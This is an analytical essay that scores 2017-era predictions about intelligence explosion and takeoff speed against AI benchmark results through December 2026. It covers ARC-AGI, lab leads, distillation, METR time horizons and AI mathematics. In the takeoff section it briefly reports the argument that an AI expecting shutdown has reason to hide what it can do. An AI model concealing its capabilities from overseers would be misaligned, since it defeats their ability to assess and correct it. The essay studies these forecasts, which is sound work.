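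| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best models | Below 5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best models | Below 1% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different set-up |

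For about four years, language models grew enormously but hardly improved on the first test, as Chollet had expected. The Decoder reported that even GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, scored only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%. Chollet took this as evidence that larger models memorise more skills without getting much better at unfamiliar problems.

Then o3, which reasons at length before it answers, broke the pattern. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". According to The Decoder, he attributed the progress since 2024 to what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system adapts to a new problem while working on it.

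Chollet was less impressed by the results on the second test. The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* quotes an interview in which Knoop put the top scores at 40–50% by December 2025. Chollet called the method "preemptive brute forcing", because developers try to guess every possible task in advance. His worry is reasonable, since a model that has practised on enough similar puzzles may be well prepared rather than general. A program can also solve some of the puzzles without any broad ability. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

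The third test is harder to explain away like this, although people argued at length about how to run it. The software around a model, which passes it the screen and stores its notes, makes a huge difference to its score. In July Zeng and colleagues got about 99% on the public games with existing models by having them write each game's rules as a program, test it and plan with it. According to eWeek, Chollet had already objected that when people build elaborate scaffolding around a model, the scaffolding is the human intelligence. He later allowed general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not software built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

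ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from different set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% in one that also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The previous model scored 7.8% in the standard set-up, so the fairest comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it won. With the more generous set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human players were ordinary members of the public, so this doesn't show that Astra beats the best people. An Astra run cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while the human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

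### One model for many kinds of work

The third step of Chollet's argument was a fair description of AI in 2017, when a Go program could only play Go. By the end of 2025 people were using the same chatbot to write software, draft letters and work through university mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a single model for operating computers, programming, science and professional work, and reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of a demanding mathematics test. OpenAI did not build the model mainly to solve Chollet's ARC puzzles, so its score on them is better evidence of generality than a contest entry's would be.

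AI ability is still uneven. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two general rankings. Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests, put GPT-6 Astra clearly first. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the 66 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. So Astra was either a large advance or no advance, depending on the choice of tasks. This is roughly what Chollet would expect if ability is a collection of skills that depend on training. If one general quantity had risen, the rankings should have agreed better.

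Chollet was also right about where the ability would come from. He held that most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and language models became capable by training on civilisation's written record. Without that text, a better network would have been useless for most of this work. But he underrated how much of the record one system could take in. When he wrote that a superhuman AI would do no better than a clever person, Yudkowsky replied, "It can't eat the Internet?" Language models have since taken in more or less all of it, which no person could do.

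### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction drawn from Chollet | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI system will be good at only one narrow kind of problem | Failed | Failed |
| Larger networks and more data will not be enough for skill at unfamiliar tasks | Held | Held |
| Nobody can make a mind much more capable by improving the brain alone | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
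| Greater brainpower will not solve major outstanding problems | Not yet tested | Failed, in mathematics |
| Greater brainpower will not bring exceptional control over circumstances | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

The first failure matters most for Good's argument. A single program that writes both code and essays should have astonished someone who believed Chollet in 2017, but not someone who believed Yudkowsky. Such a program is still specialised in human tasks, as Chollet could point out, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require anything broader.

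The second prediction comes from the ARC test, not the 2017 essay. It held in a narrow sense, because the big gains came when developers supplemented training on ever more text with long reasoning. These systems were still large neural networks, so the result counts only modestly against deep learning.

The third claim is too vague to score because Chollet's "brain" could mean two things. With the set-up held fixed, a new model raised the score on unfamiliar games from 7.8% to 62.7%, so a better brain seems to have made most of the difference. But the new model got its ability from training, and if training counts as part of a mind's surroundings, brain and surroundings did develop together.

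Mathematics is the obvious place for Chollet's claim about outstanding problems to fail first, because a mathematician needs little besides a brain and a library. By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. That does not show whether great intelligence would bring comparable power over markets, laboratories or governments, and no AI has yet been clearly superhuman in all domains.

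### Chollet's later views

In 2025, Chollet was still sceptical of the main approach, large-scale pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of data). In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that it "has plateaued on true generalization". That claim looked weaker by September 2026, when he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, as Pixel Magazine reported.

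He and his colleagues don't regard Astra as AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, was pleased that the model wrote down symbolic rules for the games, as he had long said AI would need to. He still expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks.

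Chollet can expect AGI sooner than he once did without expecting an intelligence explosion. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine could meet that definition without improving itself quickly. The foundation is now working out how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

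## Simple learning methods against accumulated knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed since 2008 about how a machine would get the ability to do many kinds of intellectual work. If a capable AI needs a huge stock of knowledge and thousands of specialised parts, no single project can supply them all, and each project will depend on the rest of the economy. But if a simple program can learn nearly everything by itself, the first team to find it might get far ahead of everyone else.

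### Hanson's many small tools

Hanson accepted that machines may become far smarter than people and that an AI economy could grow much faster than ours, but he doubted a "local" explosion, which he described in August 2017 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In that scenario, a small team with resources that are tiny by world standards finds a big improvement in the design of its AI. The better system helps the team find more improvements, and within hours to months the team and its AI are more effective than the rest of the world combined, at least at innovating or stealing. The rest of the world includes every other AI team, so the team and its AI would have to outdo those teams as well as people without AI.

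He thought this unlikely because he saw intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. He told AI Impacts that in industry, schools and companies, most of the value comes from a great many specific tools and little from the most general ones. He suspected that people who expect intelligence to have a simple secret are thinking of someone like von Neumann and assuming that he had "just five things that were better" rather than 100,000.

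The two men also drew opposite lessons from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans showed how much a better basic design, or "architecture", matters. Hanson replied that the two species' brains have much the same structure. He argued that a few modest improvements in watching others, copying their movements and controlling the voice let humans accumulate knowledge over generations, and that this knowledge explains the rest of the gap. He therefore expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture in AI too.

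### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

People have studied Go for centuries, and DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero none of what they had learned except the rules. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the training, which is a loop:

1. The network starts with random settings. Given the stones on the board, it estimates which moves are good and who will win.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using the network to pick the promising ones and judge where they lead.
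3. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search picked and the eventual winner.
4. The better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from, and the loop repeats.

Each round added only a little, but the program played millions of games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older version had used 48.

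Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson in several ways. DeepMind had discarded all the accumulated knowledge that was supposed to prevent AI from improving quickly, and got a better player. It hadn't needed a market in specialised parts either. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, it was because Google had special chips, DeepMind had the expertise to make existing ideas work, or both. The speed also surprised him. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against it, because events had been more extreme than his own position in the debate.

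Hanson agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool with a narrow job. But computer science already had superhuman tools of that kind, such as programs for sorting lists, and he saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last one anybody would need. Broad systems combine many tools, and managing the complexity becomes the main problem. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broad systems turn out to be, which is hard to infer from one narrow system.

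Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. Go is a closed world in which a computer can play any number of games. Hanson's side could therefore still assume that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn however fast one thinks, that people have collected these facts over centuries, and that AI can't absorb them from people quickly. Yudkowsky called this assumption "world-wrecking", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and asked readers to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

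### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), made a broader case against built-in knowledge. He claimed that AI researchers had spent 70 years repeating the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In his account, this helped at first but later held them back, and somebody else eventually won with a general method and far more computing power.

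The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

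This supports Yudkowsky on architecture, but because of the falling cost of computing, which he had underrated in 2008. It gives little support to his view that one project could leap ahead, because statistical methods took decades to gain acceptance in language research and cheaper computing helps everyone. Sutton also chose his cases knowing how they ended, and "simple" is a matter of degree. The vision networks he praises have a built-in human idea that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

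### Broad systems turned out to have a simple design

Language models are a much better test of Hanson's view than Go, because people use one model for a wide range of work. Their basic design is a simple stack of similar layers, and nobody writes separate parts for grammar and chemistry.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers. Its design, called a mixture of experts, has 896 small sub-networks, or experts, of which only 16 are active at a time. Training determines what each expert does. Engineers don't assign them subjects, so they are less like Hanson's specialised parts than the name suggests.

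Hanson can still cite the engineering as evidence. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Moonshot's estimate that design changes and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. One of the changes builds on methods that academics had helped develop and that appeared in late 2024. This looks like what Hanson described, a large community steadily accumulating small improvements. But these improvements are general. A better way to pass information along a text, for example, helps with law as much as with programming.

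Hanson may be right that intelligence is a huge collection of small tools. Even Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and 2.8 trillion numbers leave plenty of room for such a collection. But Hanson was wrong to think that people would have to build the tools and fit them together, because a simple training method did most of that.

### The first broad systems needed human knowledge

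Yudkowsky was wrong about the value of accumulated human knowledge. He said in the 2008 debate that "our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought AlphaGo Zero had confirmed it. But the first broadly capable systems learned from an enormous collection of human writing. Someone who believed him in 2017 would have bet on general systems that learned without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did.

Developers have also been using more training data. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount per active parameter (the adjustable numbers a model uses at any one time) has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models that anyone can download. By August 2025, developers were using about 20 times as much as a well-known 2022 analysis had recommended. Interconnects puts Anthropic's data budget in the billions of dollars. Language models also fit Sutton's argument only in part, because he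 wanted systems that could discover things as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered.

But the fallback assumption also did badly. AI can absorb recorded human knowledge in a training run of a few months. The assumption holds only for facts that nobody has written down, which an AI would have to learn from experiments or experience. Part of Yudkowsky's "world-wrecking" assumption has therefore failed, so far without the disaster he said would follow. He could reply that AI systems aren't yet capable enough for the failure to matter.

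Hanson was right that capable systems need a lot of content, but wrong about how hard it would be to get. Much of it was on the internet, where any company with enough computers could collect it.

### From self-play to tasks with checkable answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model" and the forerunner of o3. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times. A program compares each answer with the correct one, or runs the code to see whether it works, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that succeeded.

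As with AlphaGo Zero, the model learns from its own attempts, so it can find solutions that no person has shown it. The Chinese company DeepSeek came closest to AlphaGo Zero's method in January 2025 with an experimental model called R1-Zero. It still needed initial training on text, but after that it learned to reason at length by trial and error, without worked examples.

Later training of this sort can matter a great deal. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning all training after the initial phase. Post-training also includes methods other than trial and error, so this doesn't show how much trial and error contributed.

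The method works best where a computer can distinguish success from failure quickly and reliably. Go is ideal, and computer-checked proofs and software tests come close. No program can judge within a second whether a business plan is good or a drug is safe. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with "structured problems" such as protein folding. DeepMind later made a breakthrough there with AlphaFold 2, but that system learned from protein structures that biologists had determined through decades of laboratory work.

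Yudkowsky was therefore partly right that what worked in Go would work elsewhere. AI's results in mathematics made the evidence from checkable tasks much stronger in the year to December 2026. But nobody had shown by then that a system could become broadly capable through self-play without first learning from people.

### How far ahead the leaders are

If Yudkowsky was right about AlphaGo Zero, one laboratory should be able to pull far ahead of the others. The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models, available only through the developer's service or its partners, over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

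Epoch AI uses its general index to measure how many months earlier closed models reached the same score as open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does much the same with a different index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cybersecurity.

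| Date | Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, overall | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

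How far China lags behind the United States in AI depends on which capabilities are tested. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But when the British and American governments' institutes tested K3 on cyber capabilities, the subject of Amodei's estimate, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it "significantly below" the most recent leading models.

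The biggest American companies are even closer to one another. In Epoch AI's index for May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159. Eight points corresponded to about four months, so this four-point spread corresponded to about two months. The margin of error on each score was wider than the spread.

Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, gives a similar picture. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a model that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to

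1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In May 2023, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in ratings based on votes on chat answers, according to Fortune (2026). A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of the time. By March 2026, six developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 points of each other, according to Stanford's annual AI Index, as cited by the United Nations University (UNU). A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. These ratings probably understate the differences between models, because many questions are too easy to separate them.

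Nearly all these figures cover only public models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real leads could be longer.

### Why leads wear away

The leads are surprisingly short, given that the leaders have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

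Ideas spread quickly. Facebook released an open version of AlphaGo Zero in 2018, about half a year after DeepMind's announcement. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 seven months after its release. Several companies followed o1 with reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Yudkowsky's own argument also helps explain the speed, because a simple method is easier to copy than a system with thousands of special parts.

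Companies can also copy what a model has learned. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a large number of answers written by a stronger one. This worked well with DeepSeek's R1, which scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained on its answers, with slightly fewer active parameters, scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest model trained this way, with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1, still scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science.

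Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on answers from its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

Still, distillation alone probably can't close the gap. Epoch AI guesses that it makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power but not a tenfold one. Distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere, and developers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works in many settings. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, because a model that good must come mostly from Moonshot's own skill. That is an outsider's judgement, but such skill would help explain why rivals stay close even when they can't copy everything.

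Distillation also depends on the leading company selling access to its model. A company that kept its best model private would prevent rivals from training on the model's answers, but would also give up the revenue.

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Whose side | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple general methods beat hand-built parts | Yudkowsky, Sutton | Held | Held |
| The first broadly capable systems will not need human-made content | Yudkowsky | Failed | Failed |
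| AI cannot quickly absorb what people already know | Hanson, as Yudkowsky put it | Failed | Failed |
| Learning by self-play will carry over from games to open domains | Yudkowsky | Partly held | Partly held |
| Leads between major developers stay small | Hanson | Held | Held |
| They stay small even during an intelligence explosion | Hanson | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

Hanson correctly predicted that projects would stay close together, but he was only partly right about why. He thought all of them would need parts from a broad economy. They stayed close largely because they used similar methods and could copy each other, which fits another of his 2008 claims, that improvements in one project help the rest. The leaders are also nothing like the small team in the scenario he was attacking.

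The last row matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a lag of a few months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete. For closed models that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If it doubled every month, the same lag would mean closed models could handle tasks 2^4.4, or about 21, times as long.

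Rivals would therefore have to copy much faster than they do now to stay as close. But even if a rival learned the leader's methods immediately, it would still have to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. With monthly doublings, that delay alone would leave it a factor of eight behind.

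## Whether progress would be gradual or sudden

A lead of a few months matters little if AI improves steadily, but it could be decisive if AI improves in jumps. Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought AI would eventually transform the world, but they disagreed about which pattern to expect. Christiano expected the change to show up in the economy first, while Yudkowsky thought life might look fairly normal until very late.

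### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's 2018 case for a gradual takeoff goes like this:

1. Before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions of a thing are easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. The same holds for the AI before that one, and so on back.
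4. So weaker AI will already have transformed the world when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, so the loop starts weakly and speeds up. In this sense, a "slow" takeoff brings large changes sooner than a fast one, because the weaker systems also have significant effects.

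By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while doubling at the current rate takes about 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano thought merely very powerful AI might bring growth of 50% a year, and that growth would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to rise from there to 100%. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%.

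AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), ran a general version of this test on estimates of world output that reach back well before 10,000 BC. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in a period four times as long, and found two. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The other was probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, though the records are sparse. The industrial revolution counts as slow by this test, so Christiano's slow takeoff could still be very disruptive. If AI will matter as much as farming did, the record gives less reason to expect a slow takeoff.

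### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts supported the gradual view with a base rate, the frequency of sudden jumps across technologies. Its staff measure a jump by comparing new progress with the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

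AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, the price of books and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and twelve had a large jump, of more than 100 years, that clearly broke with an established trend. But AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than an average. Even so, it found only about one large, clear jump per thousand years of trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies and offers a guess that about four would show such a jump.

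Whether progress looks sudden depends heavily on the choice of measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar. Penicillin didn't put the American death rate from syphilis ten years ahead of its trend, and AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, didn't do so for the error rate in image recognition.

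AI Impacts also set aside measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, but that jump is unimportant. AI Impacts argued that if a new technology matters, some broader measure that people already track should jump too.

Sudden jumps have been rare in other technologies, which is a good reason to doubt a jump in AI unless AI differs from bridges and explosives in some relevant way. Yudkowsky thought human evolution showed such a difference.

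### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Their brains are similar in design, yet only humans build spaceships. If AI development resembles evolution, a small improvement at the right point could make AI vastly more capable.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a rough and admittedly forced comparison with evolution. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each about quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second had large effects. That step took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. An AI as capable as a chimpanzee couldn't double the economy, so the comparison implies a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's test.

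Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for having surviving offspring, not for science, technology or passing on knowledge, and that abilities can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. The same blog post compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales jump suddenly when it finally sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so much earlier.

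This reply is good, but it assumes that usefulness rises smoothly once somebody aims for it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned that assumption with an example about copying skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives for 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the chain from 10 steps to 20. Knowledge might therefore start to accumulate quite suddenly as minds improve, whatever trait is being selected for. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that what matters is which trait is selected for, and that people will select AI systems for intelligence in a way that evolution never did with chimpanzees.

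In a 2021 response to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse AI will usually exist before a more powerful one, but denied that it must have nearly as much impact. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their effect on the world. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon, and which currency came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did.

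He also gave reasons why smooth progress might not look smooth from outside. Regulators can keep a useful AI off the market for years, and an AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to hide what it can do. The blog post illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same throughout.

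Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on how AI ability would change over time and still disagree completely about its effect on the world, so ability and impact need separate scores.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure of ability that people now cite most often. They work at METR, which maintains it. METR hires skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the typical time of those who succeed as each task's length. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results of each system, which can be written as

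p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The value h is the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

An AI with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours, because it is several times faster than people on tasks it can do. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

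| Measurement published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The horizon has grown exponentially, and its growth has sped up. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) from METR's November update.

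Progress surprised forecasters in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but he saw no very large jumps.

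Opus 4.6 arrived roughly three months ahead of the trend since 2023, far short of the ten years that would make it a discontinuity. Going from 5 hours to 12 is about 1.26 doublings, which would have taken 165 days at the trend rate and instead took about two and a half months.

But on this measure almost nothing could be ten years early. At the slower, long-run rate, ten years of progress is about 18.6 doublings, or a 400,000-fold increase. To be ten years early, a model that followed Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of two million hours, or about a thousand years of one person's work. A definition based on years of past progress is very hard to meet in a field that moves this fast, and a jump far too small to qualify could still leave people unprepared. So AI Impacts was right about the task lengths, but this is weak evidence for a gradual takeoff.

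The exact horizons are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its older set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling times by less than 10%.

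In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a smooth line on METR's graph need not mean smooth progress in the underlying ability.

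*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covered much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The working-week figure is for tasks with a clear measure of success.

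### A general index and an olympiad bet

Epoch AI's capability index also shows a change of pace. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the top score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8 in the two years before that. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. By May 2026 the pace had reached about 24 points a year.

A steeper slope is easy to confuse with a jump when a graph has few points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted a graph in which METR had tracked Anthropic's models on a similar index. dprkay suspected a jump when the company's larger Mythos models appeared, with some acceleration afterwards. A jump alone fitted badly, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. This result can be read as support for either gradual or sudden progress.

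Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal under contest conditions by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

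That result favors Yudkowsky's view, though he too thought it unlikely. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so someone who had given the two views equal odds should now consider Yudkowsky's about twice as likely as Christiano's. Christiano had written beforehand that losing the bet might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

He was more wrong about the date than about how gradual progress would be. An AI slightly below the gold standard did come before one that reached it. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. Neither of the models that reached gold in 2025 solved the sixth and hardest problem.

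### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By January 2026 the record was 31%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!".

There were models in between the one that solved 5% of the problems and the one that solved almost all of them 14 months later, so the rise was less sudden than it looks. Percentages also exaggerate changes in the middle of their range. If the problems are of similar difficulty, a steadily improving model solves almost none of them for a long time and then most of them in quick succession. AI Impacts' method can't be applied to a new test because it requires an earlier rate of progress.

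Open problems in mathematics make a better test, because people had worked on them for decades. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", djbinder (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

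AI Impacts' calculation gives different answers depending on the rate chosen for comparison:

- At most 31 problems fell in the 34 years to 2025, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate 32 solutions would take about 35 years. They took half a year, so they came more than 34 years early, which is a moderate discontinuity.
- If every year had matched the record of four, 32 solutions would take eight years. They would then be seven and a half years early, just below the ten-year threshold.

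The first rate is fairer, because one exceptional year isn't a trend. So the wave, in which the rate of progress rose about seventyfold, is large enough to count as a discontinuity. But it doesn't quite fit the definition, which requires a single advance. Several models solved these problems over six months. Each solution, plotted separately, arrives about a year ahead of the old trend, and none stands out.

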